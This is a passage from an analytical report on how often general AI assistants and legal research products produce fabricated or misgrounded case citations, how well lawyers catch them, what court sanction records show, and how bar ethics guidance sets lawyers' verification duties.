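Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from each collection and agreed with 88% of the test labels for court opinions and 84% for briefs, so some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the sentence after all. Labelling errors could explain a few of the misses, but not a miss rate of 40% or more.

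In a brief with 100 citations, five of them to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would flag three of the five errors and about 12 of the 95 correct citations, at the rates in the table. The lawyer would have about 15 citations to read and would still miss two errors. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only about four correct citations but miss three errors. Explicitly telling the models to check that the cited page supports the claim raised the catch rate on court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also produced more false alarms.

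Newer models can also make a lawyer's memory less useful for spotting errors. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which had a median of more than 500 later citations. For one version of GPT-4o, the median was 105. Newer versions also put more citations in each document. Better-tailored authorities may improve a brief, but a lawyer will recognise fewer of them.

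### Counting the errors that survive

Because a more accurate tool can still leave more errors uncaught, a fair comparison counts the errors that survive checking. If a draft has n statements, a share e of them are wrong, and the lawyer catches a share d of the wrong ones, then

surviving errors = n × e × (1 − d).

Suppose two tools each write 100 statements. Tool A gets 20 wrong, and the lawyer catches 90% of those errors and misses 2. Tool B gets only 10 wrong, but the lawyer catches 70% of them and misses 3.

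This can happen even if the lawyer is equally careful with both. Suppose the lawyer looks up every case, and so catches every fabrication, but notices only half of the misgrounded statements:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated cases | 16, all caught | 4, all caught |
| Misgrounded statements | 4, of which 2 caught | 6, of which 3 caught |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 70% |
| Surviving errors | 2 | 3 |

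More of Tool B's errors get past the lawyer because it makes six misgrounded statements to Tool A's four. If it made four, the lawyer would catch 75% of its errors and miss two, the same number as with Tool A. A lower catch rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that more errors get through. If a lawyer looks up every case, a legal tool that only reduces fabrication leaves the same number of errors uncaught as before. The tool becomes riskier if it also adds errors that are hard to catch, or if the lawyer starts to check less.

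Tool B makes half as many errors in this example, so it is safer unless the lawyer's miss rate rises from 10% to 20% or more. But the formula counts all errors equally, even though a wrong page number may only embarrass the lawyer, while a missed controlling case can lose a motion.

The catch rates here are invented because no good ones are available. Williams points out that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. For example, the hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues found for Lexis and Westlaw describe answers before any lawyer has checked them.

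### What law students left in their finished work

A randomised trial comes closest to counting the errors that get past the lawyer. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) asked law students at Minnesota and Michigan to complete six typical junior lawyers' assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and a contract. The students used vLex's legal research tool Vincent AI for two assignments, OpenAI's general reasoning model o1-preview for two, and no AI for the other two.

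Three groups rotated through these conditions in different orders, so students completed every assignment under all three. According to the trial's registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), Vincent ran on GPT-4o, with legal sources and other features added. Law professors graded the work from one to seven on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The students reported their own working times.

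Accounts of the trial differ on the number of students. Michigan Law (2025), one of the two schools that ran it, gives 127, as does Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 and describes the version published in 2026. The registry entry lists 153, the planned number. The best-supported figure is 127, and ten more students would not change the conclusions.

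| | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain over no AI, in four of six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% | – |
| Time saved, in five of six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% | – |
| Hallucinations in finished work | 3 | 11 | About the same as Vincent |

The figures for the two AI tools come from LawNext's report on the 2025 preprint *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The preprint's abstract, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives only the rough comparison for students without AI.

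vLex went further in its press release on the trial, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), and claimed that students using Vincent produced even fewer hallucinations than students working unaided. With only three hallucinations to compare, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

The gap between Vincent and o1-preview is larger but still uncertain, with 3 hallucinations for Vincent and 11 for o1-preview. If all 127 students finished their work, each tool was used for 254 assignments, so there was about one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent and one per 23 with o1-preview. If the two tools were equally prone to leaving hallucinations, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

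The trial counted hallucinations only in the finished work, so its counts can't separate two possible effects. Vincent may have made fewer errors to begin with, or its links to sources may have helped students catch more of them.

Both tools improved clarity, organisation and professionalism more consistently than accuracy. The one clear gain in accuracy came with o1-preview, on an assignment about a single document that the students had in front of them. AI could make a supervising lawyer's job harder by tidying the writing without removing the mistakes, because messy writing often prompts a closer look.

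The published abstract reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, with productivity defined as the quality score divided by the minutes spent. A gain of 100% therefore doesn't mean that students worked twice as fast. Vincent's largest quality gain (15%) and largest time saving (37%) together give 1.15 ÷ 0.63, a gain of about 83%, but the preprint reported up to 115%. The difference is likely because the researchers averaged each student's own ratio, which gives extra weight to students who finished very quickly.

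An earlier trial found smaller gains in quality. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 60 Minnesota students four drafting tasks in the summer of 2023, with or without GPT-4. Quality changed by between −0.07 and +0.24 points on a four-point scale, while working time fell by 12% to 32%. The students correctly guessed which tasks GPT-4 had helped with most. This suggests they had a fair sense of the tool's strengths, though it does not show they could spot a particular error.

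Students are an imperfect stand-in for lawyers. They have less experience to help them notice when a description of a case sounds wrong, but they also have no client waiting and no court to sanction them. The result for o1-preview is also weak evidence of how a current version of ChatGPT that can search the web or CourtListener would perform, and Vincent has changed since 2024.

### Does a trusted brand make lawyers check less?

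Lawyers have relied on Westlaw and Lexis for decades, and a case that appears in an ordinary search there almost always exists. An AI-written answer in the same window, with links to the same opinions, may look equally dependable. Lawyers may then rely too heavily on the answer and discount evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias.

Research outside law gives some support to this worry. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 members of the public ask ChatGPT questions and rate their trust in the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions.

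Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a check could mean just hovering over a citation to see its web address. They had little reason to do more, since nothing depended on the answers. A lawyer signing a brief has far more at stake, so the 9.8% rate should not be applied to law firms.

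The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions apply when a lawyer who trusts the publisher receives a misgrounded citation, because the lawyer has to read an opinion to find the error.

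Encountering fabricated citations may make people check more carefully. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, John and colleagues found that those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never met one. Students who were already careful may simply have found more fabrications, so the survey cannot show which came first. But if encountering fabrications does lead people to check more, a tool that seldom invents cases will prompt them to do so less often.

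Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes the nearest experiment in law, a 2026 trial with about 100 Minnesota students. Students who used AI to combine source materials did that task 50% to 70% better than the others. They also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI, so using AI did not seem to have weakened their reasoning.

In the last stage, all the students revised their memos with AI. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. The researchers think that AI sometimes replaced careful thought. Chance could also explain some of the pattern, since unusually good drafts tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. No group revised its memos without AI, so the trial doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

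Evidence from practising lawyers is thinner. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports on a consultancy's interviews with 16 senior leaders at commercial firms. The interviews show what firms worry about, but not how often their lawyers miss errors. Mistakes from trusted products do reach court. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to LLRX.

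None of these studies tested whether a trusted legal brand makes lawyers check less carefully, so that claim is plausible but unproven. A direct test would give lawyers the same flawed memo, tell half of them that it came from Westlaw and half that it came from ChatGPT, and count the errors each group caught.

### Do links make up for lower vigilance?

Vendors reply that links make checking easier, so lawyers will do more of it. Clio argues that a lawyer using a legal tool with links can often review the authority behind a claim in seconds. It also acknowledges that searching a legal database shifts the risk from invented cases to real cases that the answer misdescribes, which makes independent review more necessary.

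Research on explanations helps reconcile the two sides. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI and software security, explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link makes a quotation easy to check. It helps less with a holding, because the lawyer still has to read and understand the passage, and it doesn't reveal an authority that the answer left out.

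Showing the relevant text should help more than linking to a whole document. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students searched legal complaints for information and judged the complaints' quality. AI highlighting cut their time by about 30% with no measured loss in the quality of their work. One-sentence AI summaries made no difference, and highlighting with a summary saved less time than highlighting alone.

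Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which two trained reviewers checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, while another kind of highlighting saved no time. The reviewers also said the first kind made them trust the summaries more. Two of the researchers behind *Building a Better Lawyer* work for Thomson Reuters. Neither study shows that highlighting helps lawyers catch misgrounded citations in a brief, but both suggest that good design can save checking time.

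Whether links reduce surviving errors depends on what lawyers do with the time they save. If a lawyer checks only a share c of the statements and catches a share d of the errors among them, then

surviving errors = n × e × (1 − c × d).

The lawyer who checked all 100 statements from Tool B and caught 70% of the errors missed three. If links let the lawyer check every statement more closely and catch 85% of the errors, the lawyer misses 1.5 on average. But if the links reassure the lawyer into checking only 40% of the statements, the average rises to 6.6, even if the lawyer catches 85% of the errors in those statements. A firm could find out which is happening by recording how many sources its lawyers open before filing.

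Full checking could also use up much of the time that AI saves, a problem that Williams calls the "verification-value paradox". The trials with law students suggest that some savings remain, since the recorded times covered the whole assignment, including any checking. But the students may have checked less than a lawyer would before filing.

### A checking sequence

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because a case that doesn't exist needs no further reading.

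| Step | What the lawyer does | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Look up the citation and compare the case name, court and year | Nearly all of it |
| Quotation | Search the opinion for the quoted words and see whose words they are | Find the words, if the full text is available |
| Holding | Read the cited passage and enough of the opinion to understand it | Show the passage and flag possible mismatches |
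| Current validity | Run a citator and read later cases that affect the point | Collect and flag later cases |
| Completeness | Research the question again, looking for controlling and contrary authority | Suggest further searches and sources |

Skipping a step can let through an error that the next step won't catch. For example, a lawyer checking the Lexis+ AI answer that relied on the overturned *Arturo D.* would probably have missed the problem by running only *Lopez* through a citator, but would have found it by reading *Lopez*. The lawyer should then have run every case named in the answer through the citator, including those mentioned only in passing.

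Software is most useful for the first two steps, where it compares a citation or quotation with a fixed record, but a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete. A second AI model can help a lawyer decide which citations to read first when checking the holding, but the miss rates in Verma's test are too high for the lawyer to skip the citations the model approves. A citator can show that a later court criticised a case, but a lawyer has to decide whether the criticism affects the point in the brief.

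Software can check completeness more easily when all the relevant material is in one document. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype that lists the facts in a witness's testimony and marks each as present, partly present or missing in an AI summary. The prototype also flags claims in the summary that the testimony doesn't fully support. In one example, a summary described a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony gave the amount without saying that it was life insurance. Farzi and colleagues have not reported testing whether the prototype helps lawyers find more errors, and a language model makes the list of facts, so the list could be incomplete.

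Legal research has no such closed list to check against. Asking the same tool whether it missed anything may just repeat the same search. Searching another database with different terms is more likely to find something new.

It may also help to do some of this work before reading the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely on AI less blindly when they have to reach their own decision first. A lawyer could spend a few minutes writing down the controlling court, the main statute and the strongest opposing argument, then check whether the answer deals with each.

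## What do court records show about each kind of tool?

Court records show that lawyers have filed fake citations after using both kinds of tool. ChatGPT appears most often, but CoCounsel, Westlaw and Lexis products appear too. The records can't show which kind is safer, because most of them don't name a tool and nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with each one.

### What Charlotin's database counts

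Most figures on this subject come from one public list. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, as Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. In October the count was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States.

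Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing, if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also lists some decisions in which a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and Charlotin says that including these is a judgment call. The list leaves out accusations that no court took up and errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court documents are easier to get.

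Entries include warnings and orders to explain a filing as well as punishments. Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12, 2026 and found 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. The data also lists amounts of money, including awards of the other side's legal fees. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

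The legal publishers' own labels offer a rough check on these numbers. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 889 American decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw with a warning about hallucinated citations, while Charlotin's count was 1,058. The three counts were close for federal courts (673, 645 and about 720) but far apart for state courts (216, 152 and about 340), so any count of state cases is probably less complete.

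The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin's list had 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The fall may shrink as he finds more decisions from those quarters. The list grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 of its cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were probably from earlier quarters.

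### Which tools are on record?

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford policy fellow Pfefferkorn took 114 American cases involving lawyers from an October 9, 2025 copy of the database, read the court orders and looked up the lawyers' firms. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%.

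The analysis counts a firm with a thousand lawyers once, just like a solo practice, and most law firms are small. The figures therefore don't show that lawyers at small firms are more careless. A fair comparison would need the number of court filings from firms of each size. It is still plausible that small firms have more trouble, because they have fewer people to check a draft and some can't afford Westlaw or Lexis.

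A tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. The table compares Pfefferkorn's breakdown with Vaquill's count from a year later. Some cases involved several tools, so the tool rows can add up to more than the number of cases in which a tool was identified.

| | Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | Vaquill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American cases involving lawyers | 114 | 587 |
| Cases that named a tool | 34 (30%) | 117 (20%) |
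| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | About 57 |
| Claude | 5 | 14 |
| Copilot | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 3 |
| Products sold to lawyers | 11 (Westlaw 6, Lexis 3, CoCounsel 1, Smokeball's Archie 1) | Roughly 30 to 40 |

The split between tools hardly changed while the number of cases grew fivefold. In both years, ChatGPT appeared in about half of the cases with a named tool, and legal products appeared in up to a third. But the share of cases with a named tool fell. In October 2026, the tool field read "Implied" for 321 of the lawyer entries and "Unidentified" for another 145.

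These counts also don't clearly separate general tools from legal ones. Pfefferkorn's figure for ChatGPT includes Ghostwriter Legal, an app built on ChatGPT, and versions that firms run in-house. Vaquill gives a range for legal products because the total depends on which products count as legal. The field usually holds only a product name, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT answered from memory or used web search or a connector to a legal database.

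### What lawyers blamed and what courts found

A tool can appear in court records because a judge traced an error to it or because a lawyer blamed it. *Hill v. Workday* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, shows how much the two can differ. In July 2025 Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer for a man suing his former employer, filed a brief that cited a nonexistent 2017 New York decision, *South Pointe Wholesale v. Vilardi*, and misrepresented the holdings of a real case.

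Cervantes testified that her firm had recently obtained CoCounsel and that she was using it for the first time. She had asked a paralegal to review the citations, but the paralegal missed this one and Cervantes did not check it herself.

In a written declaration, she said she had meant to cite a real Kentucky decision with the same name, and implied that Westlaw's citation-copying tool had glitched. At the hearing, she suggested instead that something went wrong when she pasted the citation from CoCounsel into Word.

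Magistrate Judge Peter Kang found the glitch "highly improbable", since the docket number, Westlaw number, date and court were all wrong. He thought the citation had the typical signs of an AI hallucination. But he declined to decide whether it came from CoCounsel, some other AI tool or a pasting error, because Cervantes' failure to check it was enough to justify a sanction. He admonished her and ordered her to take four hours of legal training.

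In April 2026 Kang fined the lawyer's supervisor, Lenden Webb, $1,001. This second order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026) goes a little further than the first, describing the fake citation as "caused in part by use of AI". In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision*, Webb called it "a hallucinated citation" and did not mention a glitch or pasting.

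Thomson Reuters was not a party to the case, and neither order includes a response from the company. Webb admitted reading its disclaimer about CoCounsel's accuracy, but testified that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the product could hallucinate. The court did not decide whether the representative had said this.

*Hill* is strong evidence that a lawyer filed a fake citation after using CoCounsel, but weaker evidence that CoCounsel invented it. Kang requires lawyers who use AI to keep records, such as their prompts, that show they followed his rules. Such records might have shown where the citation came from, but his findings rest on the lawyers' accounts and the citation itself.

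In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, the court rejected the attempt by a lawyer, Lindsay, to blame a legal research product for fake citations. She first declared that she alone had researched and drafted the documents, using only standard research and word-processing software. She later said that she routinely used LexisNexis's AI features. The court called the idea that an established research platform had created the citations "utterly devoid of evidence", according to Spill's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*.

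LexisNexis (2025) said in its general marketing, not in response to *Jimenez-Fogarty*, that Protégé draws on the company's own legal content instead of the open web. It also said that users can instantly check an authority "where citations include links".

Sometimes several tools contribute to the same document. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance lawsuit in California, a lawyer, Copeland, sent colleagues an outline for a brief without telling them he had partly relied on AI. He later said he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, the ABA Journal reported. Michael Wilner, whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute, spotted two errors in the resulting brief, and an associate sent him a revised version. Wilner learned that AI was behind the errors only after he ordered the lawyers to explain why he shouldn't sanction them.

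The sanction came to about $31,000, according to CEB's *A California Law Firm Just Paid $31K in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations* (2025). Copeland's statement shows that both kinds of tool were used for the outline, but not which produced the errors. A table like Pfefferkorn's would count such a case once for each product. The same problem arises in *Fletcher v. Experian*, where the lawyer named the legal research products Casetext and vLex among her sources and the court did not determine which source had produced the errors, as Vaquill notes.

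Court records may also mention a legal product that wrote none of the text. *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (National Law Review, October 2025) described a lawyer who had used Grammarly, ProWritingAid and Lexis's cite-checking tool. All nine cases in his brief were wrong in some respect, according to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case*. A cite-checking tool is supposed to find bad citations, so the failure may have been a missed or ignored warning. Grammarly and ProWritingAid each appear only once in Pfefferkorn's table, so this is probably one of the three Lexis cases.

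A court order quoted by Matuszak, a law librarian, shows how little lawyers may know about the cause. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that nobody had used a program like ChatGPT. He said that he and another lawyer had used Lexis and that his assistant had used a Lexis+ tool for analysing documents or briefs, though he wasn't sure which one.

Courts sometimes accept that a legal product misled a lawyer. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that doesn't exist. According to Charlotin's summary of the January 2026 decision, the court found that the error was inadvertent and came from relying on Bloomberg, so it refused to impose sanctions. His database lists Bloomberg Law as the AI tool, but the summary doesn't make clear whether the citation came from an AI feature or an ordinary Bloomberg page.

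Responsibility can be just as hard to divide when the recorded tool is ChatGPT. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a lawyer researched relevant cases separately, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. Charlotin lists three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones in the filing. The errors seem to have started when the lawyer used ChatGPT to turn his research into arguments.

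### Why these counts are not error rates

The number of cases on record for a tool depends on how often lawyers use it as well as how often it fails:

cases on record = filings prepared with the tool × share of those filings with an error the lawyer missed × share of those errors that end up in a decision naming the tool.

Court records show how many cases involved each kind of tool, but not how many filings lawyers prepared with each, so the rates of cases per filing are unknown. If lawyers prepared three times as many filings with general AI assistants as with legal tools, three times as many cases involving the assistants would mean that the rates were equal.

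Vaquill's figures for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity add up to about 85 mentions, against 30 to 40 for legal products, so general assistants appear two to three times as often. Which kind has more recorded cases per filing depends on how often lawyers use each. If they used both equally often for filings, general assistants would have two to three times as many cases per filing, but if they used general assistants five times as often, legal products would have about twice as many.

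Surveys don't yet show how many court filings lawyers prepare with each kind of tool. Hicks cites a 2026 report by 8am, which found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI at work. In a Law360 Pulse survey the same year, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Both figures count people, not filings. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT every day for emails and CoCounsel once a month for a brief would count as a user of general-purpose AI, but CoCounsel would be more likely to land them in Charlotin's database. A useful survey would ask lawyers how many of their recent filings they prepared with each tool, and whether they had switched on web search or a connector.

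Growing use of AI makes the recent fall in cases more encouraging. If lawyers are using AI in more filings while courts report fewer hallucinations, the number of recorded cases per AI-assisted filing is falling faster than the quarterly totals.

Even good figures on how often lawyers use each tool wouldn't account for differences between the lawyers. Suppose solo lawyers mostly use ChatGPT, while large firms buy legal products and have staff who check every citation. ChatGPT would then appear in more cases per filing even if both tools made the same errors, because fewer people would look at each draft. The kind of work matters too, since a legal tool used mainly to review contracts could make many mistakes without any appearing in a court decision.

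The 466 lawyer entries marked "Implied" or "Unidentified" could also change the comparison, since they outnumber the entries with a named tool by four to one and may not divide between tools in the same way. A lawyer facing a sanction has a reason to name a respected legal product, because relying on one sounds more reasonable than trusting a free chatbot, while a lawyer who used ChatGPT has more reason to stay vague. If many lawyers act on these incentives, legal products are overrepresented among the named tools.

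### Which errors do opponents and judges notice?

An error enters the database only if someone finds it and a court writes about it. Opposing lawyers often find fake citations, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Opponents have learned they can ask the court to make the other side pay for the time they spend on fake citations. In Illinois, a court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations.

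A real case that doesn't support the point it's cited for is harder to spot than an invented one. Even if the other side spots it, the judge may put it down to ordinary advocacy rather than AI, because lawyers overstated what cases held long before ChatGPT. A case that doesn't exist is a much clearer sign that a language model was used.

The database entries fit this explanation. Of the 50 most recent entries in a copy from late January 2026, 47 involved at least one fabricated source and two involved overturned cases. Seventeen involved a misrepresented source, but all of these also involved a fabrication or a false quotation. A few older entries involved misrepresentation alone, such as *Matter of Matos*, in which a New York court publicly censured a lawyer over three misrepresented cases.

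Misgrounded answers and reasoning mistakes were common in tests of legal research tools, so some have probably reached court. Yet they rarely appear in court records without fabrication alongside them, which suggests that opponents and judges miss many of them or don't blame AI. Fabrication may still be the most common error in filings.

This puts general assistants at a disadvantage in the counts, especially when they answer without searching, because they invent more cases. Suppose that two tools each leave 100 bad citations in court filings:

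| | General assistant | Legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated cases | 80 | 20 |
| Real cases that don't support the point | 20 | 80 |
| Fabrications noticed, at 80% | 64 | 16 |
| Unsupported points noticed, at 10% | 2 | 8 |
| Total noticed | 66 | 24 |

With these invented numbers, the general assistant would appear in the records almost three times as often as the legal tool, although both left the same number of errors in the filings. A difference in which errors people notice could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the database. The filings before the courts would also still contain 76 unnoticed errors from the legal tool and 34 from the general assistant.

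For the same reason, the fall in Charlotin's count during 2026 may overstate the improvement. As more assistants search the web or legal databases, they should invent fewer cases, which should lower the count. But the count would also fall if some of the invented cases were replaced by real cases that don't support the point they're cited for.

Better records would be most useful for identifying which tool was used. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a federal appeals court told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately "and disclose its source". If lawyers do this and attach their prompts and the tool's answers, judges will be able to tell whether CoCounsel or ChatGPT invented a case, or whether someone introduced the error while editing.

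## Do a lawyer's duties change with the tool?

A lawyer who files a brief has the same duties whether they used ChatGPT or CoCounsel to help write it. How much checking those duties require may depend on the tool, and guidance on this is mixed. In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) told lawyers that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking. In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a criminal case over briefs he had drafted with CoCounsel, and said that the duty to verify citations applies whatever tool a lawyer uses.

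### The duties behind a signed brief

American states generally base their rules for lawyers on the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes understanding the risks of the technology a lawyer uses. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have already made. It also requires them to disclose controlling decisions that they know are directly against their client, if the other side hasn't. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover supervising other lawyers and staff.

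In civil cases in the federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure imposes a further duty. A lawyer who signs and files a document certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on serious grounds for changing it. The lawyer must have formed this belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

Different duties apply at different stages of a mistake. If an AI tool invents a case and the lawyer cites it, believing it is real, the lawyer has not knowingly misled anyone but has probably breached the duty of competence and Rule 11 by not looking the case up. If the other side then reports that it can't find the case, the lawyer knows something is wrong, and the duty of candour requires a correction. The lawyers in *Mata* made their position much worse at this point by standing by the fake cases.

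If a tool misses an adverse decision that the lawyer has never heard of, the omission calls the lawyer's competence into question rather than their candour, because they can't disclose a decision they don't know about.

None of these rules mentions AI or any product. A lawyer could argue that less inquiry is "reasonable under the circumstances" when the tool is respected, but looking up a citation takes seconds, and it is hard to think of circumstances that would excuse skipping it. In *Hill v. Workday*, Judge Kang sanctioned the lawyer for not checking a citation, and did not decide whether CoCounsel had invented it.

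### What Opinion 512 allows

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its guidance on generative AI, on July 29, 2024. The opinion does not bind courts or state bars. Muchman (2024), a member of the committee, explains that lawyers need not become experts in AI, but must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do. They must also check its output, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task.

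The committee gave the example of a lawyer who has a tool summarise a large number of long contracts. The lawyer need not read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set by comparing its summaries with the documents, and found the summaries accurate.

The disputed passage allows for "less independent verification or review" when a vendor built the tool for lawyers, or when the tool does one narrow job, like suggesting ideas. This is particularly so if the lawyer's past experience gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results".

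One sentence in the passage gives two different reasons for checking less. Ideas need little checking because a bad one does no harm until someone acts on it, and that is also true of ideas from ChatGPT. Whether a product designed for lawyers needs less checking depends on how well it works. Muchman explains the passage mainly by task, writing that document review needs more checking than generating ideas. That reason is easier to defend, but the passage also says that tools built for legal practice may need less checking.

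The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (November 2024) adopted the passage word for word. It tells lawyers to treat a tool as a "virtual assistant" and its output like the work of a junior lawyer or staff member. The lawyer stays fully responsible and should "trust but verify". The opinion's main argument is that there would be no point in using a tool if lawyers had to repeat all of its work by other means.

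This argument is stronger for some checks than for others. Reading the six cases a tool has found is much quicker than finding them, so a lawyer can check every citation and still save time. Looking for cases the tool missed means repeating the research, and the lawyer has to decide how much of that is enough.

### The case against checking less

The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticises this passage. It gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who researches case law with a legal product, having used it before and never seen it invent a case. Both opinions seem to give that lawyer a reason to check less, and the lawyer could then file fake citations.

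The article makes three objections. First, it is wrong to start from trust in a technology whose main risk is plausible falsehood. Second, past experience is a poor guide because vendors keep changing their models and settings, and the ABA committee called these tools "a rapidly moving target". Third, the committee cited the Stanford study in which legal research products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, and those rates hardly justify being less careful with them.

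Even the low end of that study's figures supports the critics. If 17% of answers contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, ten answers have a 1 − 0.83^10, or 84%, chance of including at least one. A current tool should do better on routine work, but its error rate would have to be far lower before a lawyer could safely rely on its citations without reading them.

A lawyer's past experience with a product is also evidence only about the errors they looked for. A lawyer who has checked only that the product's cases exist may have good evidence that it seldom invents cases, but none about how often it misstates them.

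On contracts, the article objects that the ABA's example leaves out how much is at stake, whether the sample is representative, and whether the vendor has changed the tool since the test. The size of the sample matters as well. If a tool gets a share e of its summaries wrong, and the lawyer checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding no errors = (1 − e)^n.

A tool that gets one summary in ten wrong would show no errors in a test on 20 contracts about 12% of the time. To cut that risk to 5%, the lawyer would need to check 29. Ruling out a 1% error rate with the same confidence would take about 300, and a tool with that error rate would still produce around ten bad summaries in a set of 1,000. That may be acceptable for a first look through old supply agreements, but not if one missed clause could cause an acquisition to fail.

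The ABA committee and its critics disagree less than the article's title suggests. The article proposes that lawyers verify "according to risk", and both sides think the amount of checking should depend on the task. They disagree over whether lawyers can check legal research less when the tool is labelled as legal and has a good track record, and the critics have the stronger argument on that point.

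More recent guidance gives checking AI output more prominence. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, has a guideline on "Diligence and Verification of AI-Assisted Work", separate from the one on competent use.

### A brief from CoCounsel: *United States v. Farris*

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) began as an appeal against a prison sentence. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky, and the judge increased the sentencing range because of Farris's leadership role in drug trafficking. Steven Howe, his court-appointed, publicly funded lawyer, challenged that increase.

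The judges first became suspicious because Howe's main brief reached them as a file named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. One was attributed to the official commentary to the sentencing guidelines, and the other two to the court's own decisions in *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up between sources was unlikely.

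Howe had also misstated what both cases decided. His brief said the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld one. The court in *Anthony* did set aside an increase, but over how to count the participants in the crime, which had nothing to do with Farris. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone, although the actual defendant had conceded that he did.

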